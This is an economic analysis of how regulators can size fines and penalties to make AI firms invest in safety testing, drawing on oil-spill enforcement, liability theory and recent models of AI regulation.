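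The penalty sometimes needs two adjustments. If testing also wins customers from rivals, the firm already has some reason to test, and the 1 in the numerator becomes 1 − R′(ê), where R′(ê) is what the last dollar of testing earns the firm. With the commercial earnings assumed earlier, R′(ê) is 0.2 and the penalty falls to 320 million dollars. A regulator that charged 400 million anyway would push effort up to 5 million, which wastes very little. Polinsky and Shavell show that if each penalty costs the state an amount k to impose, the regulator should add k to the fine, because the harm has caused that expense too.

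### One penalty for different firms

Cohen's penalty does not change with the firm's technology. In his example, a larger tanker spills more oil on average with the same precautions, so its owner should spend more on prevention. The fine for a given spill is the same for every ship, but the owner of the larger tanker expects to pay more in fines, which is enough to make him spend more on prevention.

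AI firms also differ in how dangerous their systems are and how well their tests work. The table below shows how four firms respond to the same $400 million penalty, assuming the harm costs $200 million and investigators trace half of all cases.

| Firm | Probability of harm with no testing | Effort it chooses (million dollars) | Resulting probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original firm | 10% | 4.6 | 1% |
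| System twice as dangerous | 20% | 6.0 | 1% |
| Tests half as effective per dollar | 10% | 6.4 | 2% |
| Low-risk system | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

Each firm chooses the testing that minimises the sum of testing costs and expected harm for its own system. The regulator does not need to know which firm is which. If it required every firm to spend 4.6 million dollars, it would ask too little of two firms and make the low-risk firm spend that much to prevent about 0.9 million dollars of expected harm.

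### Strict liability and negligence

Cohen's penalty is a strict liability rule, because the firm pays however careful it was. He shows that a negligence rule, under which the firm pays only if its care fell short of a standard, can produce the same effort. Suppose the AI firm owes 400 million dollars for a traced harm if it spent less than 4.6 million on evaluation, and nothing otherwise. Spending less than the standard would cost it at least 6.6 million in evaluation and expected penalties, so it spends the 4.6 million.

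A negligence rule works with a smaller penalty, anything above about 147 million dollars, because a firm that meets the standard avoids the whole penalty. But the regulator must know the best level of effort for each firm and find out how much effort the firm actually made. Cohen concludes that strict liability is better whenever checking effort costs money.

Strict liability has two further advantages. First, it gives firms a reason to invent better tests, because they pay for all the harm they cause. A firm that only has to meet a standard based on existing technology lacks that reason. Second, it discourages firms from releasing systems that cost society more than they are worth. Suppose a system earns 5 million dollars, which is all it is worth to anyone, while testing costs 4.6 million and the expected harm to outsiders is another 2 million. Under strict liability, the firm expects to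 pay 6.6 million for testing and penalties, so it does not release the system. Under negligence, it pays only for testing, so it releases the system. Polinsky and Shavell call this tendency to do too much of a harmful activity a fundamental disadvantage of fault-based rules, among which they include safety regulation.

Strict liability may keep a worthwhile system off the market if the system is worth more to the public than the firm can earn from it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical study of companies that supply and use AI models, found that fines raise investment in safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI, which might slow adoption.

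Polinsky and Shavell also point out that a fault standard covers only the behaviour it specifies. An inspector can easily see whether a factory has installed a scrubber to clean its emissions, but not whether the factory maintains it. Repairing flaws is the AI firm's equivalent of maintaining the scrubber. Under a harm penalty of 400 million dollars, releasing a system with a known flaw costs the firm an expected 200 million, so it repairs the flaw even if that means losing 20 million in sales.

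*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that negligence may also be hard to prove when an AI agent causes harm, because the harm may be hard to predict and it is then difficult to show that the developer should have foreseen it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts that American product liability law moved towards strict liability in the mid-twentieth century because people injured by products had similar trouble proving that the manufacturer had been careless. Courts have since drifted back towards negligence in cases about design and warnings. An AI firm's failure to test might well count as a design question, so a regulator that wants strict liability probably has to legislate for it.

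### Risk and uncertain damage

Cohen's result assumes a risk-neutral firm. Under the 400-million-dollar penalty, an AI firm that tests as much as the regulator wants still has a one-in-200 chance of owing the full amount. A large company with many shareholders might treat this as an expected cost of 2 million dollars, but a smaller firm could test too much or leave the market to avoid the risk. Cohen expects risk-averse firms to spend too much on prevention and pass the cost to customers. He shows that checking a firm's effort then becomes valuable, because the regulator can avoid punishing careful firms for bad luck. Polinsky and Shavell similarly conclude that the best fine for risk-averse people tends to be lower, and that fault-based rules impose no risk on those who comply.

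Insurance is another remedy. Writing after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, Cohen (2010) argued in *Deterring Oil Spills* that a policy that excludes negligence and rule violations keeps much of the firm's incentive to take care. Insurers may also inspect the firms they cover. He criticised the American public fund that pays for spills when the responsible firm is unknown, bankrupt or past its liability limit. Producers finance the fund through a tax on every barrel, whatever precautions they take, so it weakens their incentive to prevent spills. An industry-wide fund for AI harms would have the same defect unless it charged riskier firms more.

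The regulator must also know how much the harm cost. In the AI firm's case, moderate mistakes add fairly little to total cost. If the regulator thinks the harm costs 100 million dollars and charges 200 million, total cost rises from 6.6 to 7.2 million. If it overestimates the harm by a factor of two, total cost rises to 7.0 million. Equally large mistakes about the probability of detection have the same effects. But if the regulator thinks the harm costs 20 million, it charges 40 million, the firm does no testing, and total cost rises to 20 million.

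The regulator can announce a multiple of whatever damage occurs and measure the damage afterwards, so it does not have to estimate it in advance. Polinsky and Shavell consider this an advantage of penalizing harm, since actual damage is often easier to establish than the expected damage from a risky act. The regulator could also charge the average damage for each type of harm, because the firm responds to the penalty it expects rather than the one it ends up paying. These approaches work better for data breaches or stolen money, where losses can be counted, than for damage to elections or public trust.

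### Tracing harm to a model

Tracing is probably the hardest assumption to satisfy for AI. Someone must notice the harm, connect it to a particular system and prove the connection, and d is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the right penalty for the AI firm rises from 400 million to 4 billion dollars.

A developer also has defences that the owner of a leaking tanker lacks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes how a developer could argue that a user who jailbroke its model, tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, broke the chain of causation. The developer would have to identify the user, prove the jailbreak and possibly show that its safeguards were adequate. That last requirement brings evidence about the developer's care back into a case that strict liability was supposed to simplify. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that courts should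 examine how authority was divided between the person and the AI system when they can reconstruct it, but concedes that pure strict liability serves victims better when that evidence is missing.

Several companies may also share responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis of accident law to the chain of data suppliers, model developers and companies that use the models. If several of them can reduce the harm, a rule that exempts any of them from liability encourages that company to do too little. Dividing the penalty between companies also weakens their incentives. If the AI firm always pays half the 400 million dollars and its customer pays the rest, the firm behaves as though the penalty were 200 million and spends 3.2 million on testing instead of 4.6 million. To give both companies the full incentive, the regulator would have to collect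 the full penalty from each.

According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides responsibility for discrimination between developers and the companies that deploy their systems, in proportion to fault. The study also cites research by Best and Donohue on American states where victims recover nothing if they are mostly to blame. Juries in those states were less likely than juries in states without this rule to assign victims more than half the fault, which suggests that some juries adjust their findings to avoid a harsh result. Polinsky and Shavell argue that large fines may also make juries less willing to convict. Raising F could therefore lower d, so the regulator cannot treat the two as independent.

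The regulator can also invest in tracing harm to its source. In the 1970s the Coast Guard developed aircraft surveillance that could find oil spills at night, and a laboratory test that matched spilled oil to its source. Requiring AI firms to keep records of how people use their systems might serve the same purpose, but would raise privacy concerns.

### A standard that reacts to harm

The tracing problem is especially severe for social media platforms. Khan and Wright (2022) modeled penalties for them in *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort*, first circulated in 2021. A platform can limit false and inflammatory posts, but moderation costs money and reduces the engagement that advertisers pay for. Its effort e costs c(e) and lowers the probability h(e) of a harmful event, such as the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, that does damage D to society. A penalty of D for every event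 would produce the best level of effort, as Cohen's formula implies when detection is certain. Khan and Wright consider this impractical because individuals commit the violence, platforms can deny having caused it, and D is hard to estimate beforehand.

Khan and Wright consider a public standard that requires a certain level of effort from the platform. If the standard is fixed, no fine for failing an audit, however large, will make the platform do more than the standard requires. A fixed standard also weakens over time, because the people who spread disinformation learn to get around it. Khan and Wright therefore let the public react to harm. The required effort jumps to a high level after a harmful event, then drifts down until the next one.

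The platform now has a reason to do more than the current standard requires, since extra effort makes a harmful event, and the strict regime that follows, less likely. Their result implies that the platform settles at an effort ê where

c′(ê) = γ · |h′(ê)| · Δ.

The left-hand side is the marginal cost of effort. On the right, |h′(ê)| is how much a little more effort lowers the probability of harm, γ is the weight the platform gives to the next period relative to this one, and Δ is how much worse off the platform is under the strict regime. The socially optimal effort satisfies c′ = |h′| · D, where D is society's loss from the harmful event. The two conditions match only if γ · Δ = D, so the platform's discounted loss from the public's reaction must equal society's loss from the event.

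The standard must therefore rise above the best level of effort. If it rose only to that level, a platform already working there would lose nothing from the change (Δ would be zero) and would have no reason to keep up its effort. This overreaction is a wasteful way to create an incentive, because excessive moderation uses up resources while a fine only transfers money. Khan and Wright do not recommend it as practical policy.

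They also prove that even a regulator that has full access to the platform's data and knows both h and D cannot set a standard that always induces the best effort unless it knows the platform's costs. A regulator can set a penalty equal to D without knowing those costs. Regulators that give up on harm-based penalties because harm is difficult to trace therefore need to learn much more about each firm.

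### Firms that hide harm

So far the probability of detection has been outside the firm's control, but an AI firm could lower it by keeping fewer records or making its system's output harder to recognise. If the firm could halve the probability from 0.5 to 0.25, then under a 400-million-dollar penalty it would spend only 3.2 million dollars on testing. Its total expected cost would fall by 1.4 million dollars, so it would pay up to that amount for the concealment. Once a harm has occurred, the same reduction in the probability of detection is worth 100 million dollars to the firm.

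Raising the penalty to compensate for the lower probability of detection also makes further evasion more attractive. Cohen recognised this problem and proposed requiring firms to report their own spills, with severe punishment for those that don't. American law already worked this way. A ship's operator faced a 5,000-dollar penalty for a spill, but up to 10,000 dollars and a year in jail for failing to report it.

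In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) added self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement. They found that it saves the cost of detecting those who report and reduces their risk, because they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. The regulator could charge the AI firm 200 million dollars for a harm that it reports, and slightly more than 400 million for one that investigators trace without its help. A firm that stays silent expects to pay a little over 200 million, so it reports. Its expected payment for each harm is still 200 million, so it has the same incentive to test as before.

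If the firm can reduce its chance of detection to 0.1 through evasion, the penalty for silence must exceed 2 billion dollars to make reporting worthwhile. In general, unless concealment is itself costly, the penalty for silence must exceed the penalty for a reported harm divided by the lowest probability of detection the firm can achieve.

A duty to report harm discourages testing less than a duty to report test findings, because a firm cannot escape the duty to report harm by leaving its system untested. The firm could still avoid learning what its system does after release, so the regulator might also need to require firms to monitor their systems in use.

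### Harm that comes too late or is too large

Suppose the AI system causes harm soon after release but investigators need ten years to trace it. To a firm that discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year, a penalty of 400 million dollars in ten years is equivalent to one of about 154 million today. The firm would spend 2.7 million dollars on evaluation, and the probability of harm would be 2.6 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Charging interest on the penalty at the firm's discount rate would correct this, provided that the firm still exists by then and its managers care about what happens after they leave.

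Interest does not help if the harm is larger than anything the firm could pay. A harm of 50 billion dollars with a detection probability of 0.5 requires a penalty of 100 billion. If a disaster is large enough to disrupt the courts, there might be no one to collect even what the firm could pay. The regulator has to act before harms of this kind occur.

### The Coast Guard's fines

Cohen compared his formula with what the United States Coast Guard charged. The Coast Guard had an estimated 87 per cent chance of detecting a spill over 10,000 gallons and a 70 per cent chance of then finding the source. Together these give a detection probability of about 60 per cent. Cohen put the damage at 3.75 dollars a gallon if nobody cleaned up the oil. Dividing by 0.6 gives a penalty of 6.25 dollars a gallon, which he treated as an upper limit, since cleaning up some of the oil may cost less than leaving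 it.

| Spill (gallons) | Average fine (1981 dollars) | Fine plus cleanup cost | Upper limit of the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 522 | 1,563 | 313 |
| 500 | 772 | 4,500 | 3,125 |
| 10,000 | 1,420 | 23,930 | 62,500 |
| 100,000 | 1,810 | 100,321 | 625,000 |

Firms paid too much for small spills and probably too little for large ones. A 50-gallon spill did about 187 dollars of damage, yet the law required a cleanup that cost over 1,000 dollars. Cohen suggested that the legal maximum fine of 5,000 dollars might be too low for large spills. His figures for small spills are uncertain because the Coast Guard may have detected far fewer than 60 per cent of them. If so, higher penalties for small spills would be justified.

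The Coast Guard did not make full use of its powers. The average fine across 5,103 spills from 1973 to 1977 was 510 dollars, and about 17 per cent of the spillers it identified paid no fine. Fines for deliberate spills were two to four times those for spills of unknown cause, so the Coast Guard took fault into account although the law didn't require it to. Cohen also found that spills were smaller where the Coast Guard patrolled ports and watched ships transfer oil, but not where it inspected ships for compliance. That fits his theory that tracing matters more than checking precautions, though he did not measure whether inspections prevented some spills altogether.

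In a later commentary, Cohen cited a 2000 study by Weber and Crew, which estimated that raising the fine for large oil spills from one to two dollars a gallon cut the amount spilled by half. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 had already raised the maximum fine to 1,000 dollars a barrel, or about 24 dollars a gallon. The annual volume spilled in American waters fell from about 5 million to 600,000 gallons after the Act, but the Act also required double hulls and spill prevention plans, so the fall cannot be credited to the penalties alone.

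Fines were low outside oil cases too. Polinsky and Shavell cite another study by Cohen, from 1989, which found that monetary sanctions on corporate offenders, excluding restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits, averaged 33 per cent of the harm caused. At that rate, the AI firm would face a penalty of 66 million dollars, spend 1 million on evaluation and release a system with a 6 per cent chance of serious harm.

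## Penalties for missing or deficient evaluations

The regulator can collect an act-based penalty as soon as an inspection finds the required evaluation missing or deficient. It therefore has to set the amount before it knows how much damage will occur.

Polinsky and Shavell (2000), in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, illustrate the choice between penalising harm and penalising the act that risks it with a chemical storage tank, an example that Gawande and Bohara retell. A substandard tank has a 10 per cent chance of rupturing and doing 10 million dollars of harm. If the state penalises ruptures and always finds out whose tank it was, the right penalty is 10 million dollars. If it penalises the use of a substandard tank and always detects it, the right penalty is 1 million dollars, the expected harm. A risk-neutral owner of a substandard tank expects to pay 1 million dollars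 either way.

### Two ways to size the fine

Inspectors cannot visit everyone. If they visit with probability q, the regulator has to divide by q, just as it divided by the probability of detection when it penalised harm:

A = (expected harm from the omission) / q,

where A is the act-based fine. If inspectors see one tank in ten, the fine for a substandard tank is 10 million dollars. Gawande and Bohara derive the same rule for ships. Their fine for a given number of safety violations is the spill damage and cleanup cost to expect from a ship with that many violations, divided by the probability that an inspection finds them.

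Suppose now that the AI firm faces no penalty for harm, so the fine for inadequate evaluation must provide all the deterrence. Skipping evaluation raises the expected harm to outsiders from 2 to 20 million dollars. At a 10 per cent chance of inspection, the fine must be 180 million dollars for the expected fine to equal the 18 million in added harm.

The regulator could instead start from what the firm saves. Suppose the firm owes A whenever an inspector finds that it spent less than the required e*, and inspectors make no mistakes. A firm that falls short pays the same fine however much it spent, so if it is going to break the rule it may as well spend nothing. It then saves e* and expects to pay q · A. It complies if

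q · A ≥ e*, so the minimum fine is A = e* / q.

For the AI firm, the minimum fine is 4.6 / 0.1 = 46 million dollars. If the firm has its own reasons to test, the formula uses the most the firm can gain by falling short instead of e*. With the commercial earnings assumed earlier, the firm would test a little without any rule. Its gain from stopping there is 1.6 million dollars, so the minimum fine drops to 16 million. If the law also makes the firm repair every flaw it knows about, the gain from not looking for flaws is 2.8 million and the minimum fine is 28 million.

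The harm-sized fine is larger than the minimum fine whenever the evaluation prevents more harm than it costs. In the AI firm's case it is about four times as large. Either fine then leads the firm to comply, but only the minimum fine does so when the requirement costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose that a sound tank costs 1.5 million dollars more than a substandard one and that inspectors see every tank. An owner who faces the harm-sized fine of 1 million will pay it and keep the old tank. Society is better off, since a new tank would prevent only 1 million dollars of harm. The minimum fine of 1.5 million would make him replace it. The low-risk AI firm, with a 0.5 per cent chance of causing harm, is in the same position. It would rather risk its harm-sized fine of about 9 million dollars than spend 4.6 million on testing, but the minimum fine of 46 million would force it to test.

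A regulator that has settled on the level of evaluation it wants from firms needs the minimum fine that makes them comply. A fine that matches the harm suits a regulator that doubts whether its standard is right for every firm, because each firm then decides whether meeting the standard is worth the cost.

The two fines also require different knowledge. The harm-sized fine requires a forecast of the harm that will follow from a given deficiency, and such forecasts are poor. Gawande and Bohara asked Coast Guard staff how likely a one-million-gallon spill was from a ship with, say, twenty violations, and the answers varied widely. An AI regulator would probably do no better at predicting the harm from a missing red-team exercise. The minimum fine requires an estimate of what the firm saves, which an accountant might supply. But if the estimate is 4.6 million dollars and the firm actually saves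 5 million, it will ignore a fine of 46 million and do no testing at all. The regulator can guard against this by setting the fine well above the minimum, which has no downside as long as inspectors never accuse a compliant firm.

### Smaller fines, more firms fined

The AI firm's penalty for causing harm was 400 million dollars, compared with 46 million for skipping evaluation. Gawande and Bohara give the size of harm-based penalties as one reason to prefer act-based fines, since a heavy penalty for oil spills might keep ships out of the trade. Smaller fines also suit owners who are averse to risk. Inspectors may find it easier to see how well an owner maintains a ship than to catch its crew washing out oil tanks in coastal waters. Similarly, it is probably easier to read an AI firm's test logs than to trace the harms it causes.

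However, Garoupa and Obidzinski's *The Scope of Punishment* found that act-based and harm-based penalties deter risk-neutral offenders equally well, but that act-based penalties punish more people because most risky acts end without harm. Suppose 1,000 firms like the AI firm all skip evaluation. About 100 of their systems cause harm, and investigators trace 50 of those harms, so 50 firms pay 400 million dollars each. If the regulator instead inspects one firm in ten and sets the fine at 200 million dollars, ten times the expected harm of 20 million, 100 firms pay. The average firm pays 20 million in both cases. If all 1,000 firms comply, harm-based penalties punish more firms, because accurate inspectors fine nobody while five careful firms still pay the harm penalty.

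Since only the product q · A matters to a risk-neutral firm, a regulator could save money by inspecting rarely and fining heavily. The Coast Guard did the opposite. Gawande and Bohara report that it examined American tank vessels every year and inspected their hulls about every two years, yet imposed no monetary penalties for the violations it found. It expected the owner to fix them by the next inspection. They suggest that the law or the agency's own rules prevented heavy fines for violations, which left frequent inspection as the only way to raise the pressure. (Whom to inspect, when inspectors are scarce, is a separate problem.)

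If the only penalty is an order to fix the problem, a firm will always skip evaluation. It saves the whole cost if no inspector comes, and if one does, it pays only what it would have paid anyway. Combining the order with a fine helps a little. The firm then complies if q · (A + e*) ≥ e*, so the minimum fine is e* · (1 − q) / q, or about 41 million dollars instead of 46 million.

### Inspectors who make mistakes

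Evaluation records are hard to judge, so inspectors will miss some shortfalls and accuse some firms that did everything required. Let h be the probability that an inspector who visits a non-compliant firm catches the shortfall, and let f be the probability that he wrongly faults a compliant one. A firm that skips evaluation expects to pay q · h · A. A firm that complies pays e* and also expects to pay q · f · A in undeserved fines. It complies if

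A ≥ e* / [q · (h − f)].

If inspectors catch 80 per cent of shortfalls and wrongly accuse 10 per cent of compliant firms, the minimum fine for the AI firm is 4.6 / (0.1 × 0.7), or about 66 million dollars.

| Shortfalls caught | Compliant firms accused | Minimum fine (million dollars) | Average undeserved fine (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 46 | 0 |
| 80% | 0% | 58 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 58 | 0.6 |
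| 80% | 10% | 66 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 40% | 115 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 30% | 230 | 6.9 |

For a given fine, the firm's incentive to comply depends only on the difference between h and f. If h is 80 per cent and f is 10 per cent, the regulator can lower the minimum fine to 58 million dollars either by catching ten more of every hundred shortfalls or by no longer accusing any compliant firms. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) attribute this result to the standard theory of law enforcement, in which convicting the innocent weakens deterrence as much as acquitting the guilty. If inspectors accuse compliant firms as often as negligent ones, no fine works, because the firm's expected fine is the same whether or not it complies.

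The two mistakes do differ in how much they cost a compliant firm. Its average undeserved fine is e* · f / (h − f), which doesn't depend on the inspection rate q. More frequent inspections lead to more false accusations, but they lower the minimum fine proportionally. With the least accurate inspectors in the table, a compliant firm pays 4.6 million dollars for evaluation and an average of 6.9 million in fines, so it will leave the market if it earns less than 11.5 million. With accurate inspectors, it would stay as long as it earned 4.6 million. Reducing error is therefore worth some public money. Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, studied how much it is worth and how errors change the best fine and the best probability of imposing it.

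The formula assumes that inspectors are equally likely to catch a small shortfall and a large one. In practice, a firm that skipped one test in fifty will often pass. Let s(e) be the probability that an inspector fails a firm that spent e. The fine then follows the same formula as the harm penalty, with q in place of d and s in place of p:

A = 1 / (q · |s′(e*)|).

Suppose that s(e) = exp(−e/2), so inspectors fail every firm that did no testing and 10 per cent of those that spent 4.6 million dollars on it. With h = 1 and f = 0.1, the earlier formula gives a minimum fine of 51 million. But a firm facing that fine would stop at 1.9 million, as it would under the harm penalty of 102 million. The fine has to reach 200 million before the firm spends 4.6 million. At 400 million it would spend 6 million, because more testing keeps reducing the risk of a false accusation. Uncertain inspections can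 thus lead firms to test too little or too much.

### A pass mark or a sliding fine

A fine that depends only on whether a firm met the standard gives a firm that will miss it no reason to spend anything on evaluation. Suppose the AI firm's board caps evaluation spending at 4 million dollars, which is too little to meet the standard. Spending the 4 million would cut expected harm from 20 million to 2.7 million dollars, but the firm would owe the same fine as if it had spent nothing, so it spends nothing.

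The obvious remedy is to make the fine grow with the shortfall. But a fine of 10 dollars for every missing dollar, with a 10 per cent chance of inspection, costs the firm on average exactly what it saves on each dollar. If the rate is slightly lower, the firm cuts its evaluation to zero. The sliding fine has to follow the harm instead:

A(e) = 200 · [p(e) − p(e*)] / q.

The AI firm's fine would be 180 million dollars with no evaluation, 54 million if it spends 2 million on evaluation, 7 million if it spends 4 million, and nothing if it spends 4.6 million. The first dollars spent on testing reduce the fine most because they prevent the most harm. Because its expected fine equals the extra expected harm, the firm voluntarily spends 4.6 million.

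The table compares three fines, all designed for a 10 per cent chance of inspection, when the true chance turns out to be lower.

| True chance of inspection | Effort under a flat fine of 46 million | Effort under a flat fine of 180 million | Effort under the sliding fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 0 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

A large flat fine produces full compliance up to a point and none beyond it, while effort falls gradually under the sliding fine. The sliding fine also works for firms that test less efficiently. A firm whose tests are half as effective per dollar would have to spend $9.2 million to reduce its risk to 1 per cent. Under the sliding fine it spends $6.4 million, leaving a 2 per cent risk, and pays an average of $2 million in fines. Testing and expected harm then total $10.4 million, compared with $11.2 million if the regulator forced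 the firm to reach 1 per cent.

A fine that rises with the shortfall is harder for the inspector to set, because he must measure how far the firm fell short and what the gap implies for risk, whereas under a pass mark he only decides whether the firm passed. Counting violations, as in Gawande and Bohara's model, is a compromise, because the inspector only has to count and each deficiency still adds to the fine. They show that a fine on violations can fully replace a penalty for harm only if the violations reveal everything about the owner's effort that affects the risk of a spill. An AI firm with complete benchmark records but a careless red team would have no violations to count. A reasonable design for evaluations might use a pass mark for whether the firm ran each test and raise the fine in a few steps according to how many it left out.

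### Auditing whether a model has forgotten

The probability that an inspector catches a shortfall depends partly on how thoroughly they check. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models how an inspector chooses that level of effort in the case of machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Privacy laws in the European Union and China let people ask a company to delete their personal data. Deleting the stored copy doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, and unlearning makes the model less accurate, so a company has reason to do it badly.

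In the model, the company that operates the AI system chooses how much trace of the deleted data to leave, written ε. Zero means complete removal, and an infinite ε means ignoring the request. The loss of accuracy is proportional to η² / ε, where η is the share of the training data that people have asked the company to delete. The auditor chooses the number of tests, m, and pays for each. One failed test is enough to fail the audit, and the probability of failing is

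1 − exp(−m · ε).

A company that fails pays a fine and must redo the unlearning to a required minimum level.

More tests and higher fines both lead to more thorough deletion, but with diminishing returns, because removing the last traces does the most damage. In the simulations, most of the improvement came by the time the fine reached about twice the cost of a single test. Lin and colleagues conclude that very heavy fines impose costs without improving compliance much.

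Lin and colleagues also find that the auditor may do best to run fewer tests as deletion requests increase, though only when fines and the volume of requests are both high. More requests make unlearning more damaging, so the company does it less thoroughly and is easier to catch. With a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per test, their formula has the auditor run about seven tests on a company that leaves a trace of 0.1, and catch it half the time. If the company leaves a trace of 1, three tests catch it 95 per cent of the time. They note that China has reduced required audits while some European countries have increased them, which fits their prediction, but China and those countries differ in many other ways.

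In this model, the auditor always does better by announcing in advance how intensively it will audit, although regulators usually keep this secret. The announcement may lead the company to delete less thoroughly. The auditor also counts fines as income, so if fines are only transfers, as in Cohen's accounting, part of the auditor's gain does not benefit society.

The model also takes the fine as given, so a regulator can't use it to decide what fine to set. Lin and colleagues checked their formula for accuracy loss on a handwritten-digit classifier with 7,850 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The rule that one failed test fails the audit is harsh. In the simulations, the required minimum corresponds to a trace of 0.1, so a company that met it exactly would still fail at least one of seven tests about half the time.

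Failing an audit also doesn't always lead to a fine, so q in the minimum-fine formula has to be the chance that a firm with a shortfall pays one. According to a figure cited by Lin and colleagues, only 1.3 per cent of investigations by European data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 led to fines, though many of those investigations may have found nothing wrong. If the regulator fined only half the deficient firms it found, the AI firm's minimum fine would double to 92 million dollars.

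### Checking before release or after

A regulator can inspect an evaluation before the firm releases the system or wait until something goes wrong. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, separates two decisions that people often confuse: which stage of development a rule applies to and when the regulator checks compliance. Its example is a lender that trains an algorithm to approve loans.

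A rule can apply before training, for instance by banning certain information about borrowers, but such a rule is rigid because the regulator writes it before anyone knows what the data contain. A rule can also apply to results after deployment, such as how many borrowers default. That may punish the lender for bad luck, since defaults also depend on who applies and how the economy does. Or a rule can apply to the trained algorithm before the lender uses it, for instance by requiring it to pass a stress test. Gillis and colleagues favour this last kind because it applies to what the lender controls. Regulators can't examine a human loan officer's judgment this way, because nobody can fully write down beforehand how he will decide.

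Their preference depends on how hard it is to examine the algorithm, which may require the training data and considerable expertise, while default rates are easy to measure. Results are also a better guide to conduct when the training data closely resemble the cases the algorithm is later used on, because luck then affects them less. They are likely to be a poor guide when people use an AI system in ways its developer never tested.

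A regulator can enforce even a rule about the trained system after release, by waiting for a harm and then checking whether the firm met the standard, as under a negligence rule. In the AI firm example, inspecting one in ten of 1,000 compliant releases beforehand takes 100 inspections, while inspecting only after traced harms takes about five. But waiting makes a firm that skips evaluation less likely to be inspected, so the smallest fine that deters skipping rises from 46 million dollars to the negligence rule's 147 million.

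Early checks also have a benefit that fines don't. If the inspector can hold up a release until the firm has done its testing, each deficient system he finds causes 2 million dollars of expected harm instead of 20 million. This reduction matters most for harms too large for any fine to cover.

### When a low standard makes AI less safe

A standard set below what a firm would do anyway has no effect by itself, but it does harm if meeting it excuses the firm from other penalties. If the AI firm spends 1.4 million dollars on testing for commercial reasons, a rule that requires 1 million changes nothing. But suppose the firm spends 4.6 million because it faces the harm penalty of 400 million dollars, and the law then waives that penalty for firms that spend at least 2 million. The firm cuts its spending to 2 million, and the probability of serious harm rises from 1 to 3.7 per cent.

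A low standard can also do harm when two companies share the work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, the study of perverse incentives that PYMNTS reported on, model a company that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The companies agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the system to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. In the simplest version, with the constants set to 1, the companies' profits are

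developer: δ · β₁ − β₀²
specialist: (1 − δ) · β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²,

where δ is the developer's share of revenue. Safer products earn more, and each further improvement costs more than the last. With an even split and no rule, each company contributes 0.25 and the final safety level is 0.50.

Now suppose the regulator requires a final level of 0.49 from the specialist and nothing from the developer. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway and still makes a tiny profit. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from 0.19 to 0.005, and the product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule.

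With the even split held fixed, the formulas imply that a minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety by up to a quarter. A minimum between 0.50 and 2 raises safety, and above 2 the companies abandon the product. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone lowers safety. The range of harmful rules is wider when the developer takes more of the revenue. The same effect appeared in simulations where the companies chose both safety and performance, again when the minimum was just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist.

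Rules on both companies have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Both would have liked to invest more, but neither could trust the other to follow through once its own investment was sunk. Laufer and colleagues prove that requiring both companies to go slightly above their unregulated levels always leaves both better off. They suggest this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

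Their model assumes that companies comply, and leaves out inspections and fines. However, under the 0.49 rule, once the developer has stopped investing, the specialist earns 0.005 by complying and 0.0625 by ignoring the rule and making only the improvement that pays for itself. The expected fine therefore has to exceed the difference, 0.0575, which is more than ten times the specialist's profit from complying. If the expected fine falls short and the developer had counted on the rule, the final safety level is 0.25, half of what the companies would have reached with no rule.

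*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models one AI provider with several competing customers and finds that minimum safety levels raise investment, whether they apply to the provider or to its customers. It attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' finding that minimums can backfire to their model's simpler costs and lack of competition between specialists. Timing may matter too. In the competing-customers model, the provider invests first and then negotiates its fee, so a safer system can command a higher price. Laufer and colleagues' developer has already fixed its share of the revenue, so it loses less by cutting safety investment. Neither study tests which timing is closer to real contracts. The competing-customers model also covers only ordinary errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes, and even there a strict minimum may drive the provider out of the market.

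## Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The 400 million dollar penalty for a traced harm works only if the AI firm expects to pay it. Limited liability can undermine the penalty, either because a smaller firm does not have 400 million dollars or because the law bars the regulator from collecting that much even from a firm that does.

If a law caps the penalty at 100 million dollars, the firm spends 1.8 million dollars on evaluation instead of 4.6 million, and the chance of serious harm is 4 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Raising the nominal fine above the cap does not change these figures.

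Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay what a court or regulator orders. *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) cites a 1986 article by Steven Shavell for the idea. A firm that has $100 million loses the same amount whether its system causes $200 million or $50 billion in damage, so it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster. Cohen adds that the prospect of bankruptcy can make a risk-neutral firm act as if it enjoyed risk. The firm avoids the certain cost of prevention, and other people bear most of the loss if things go badly.

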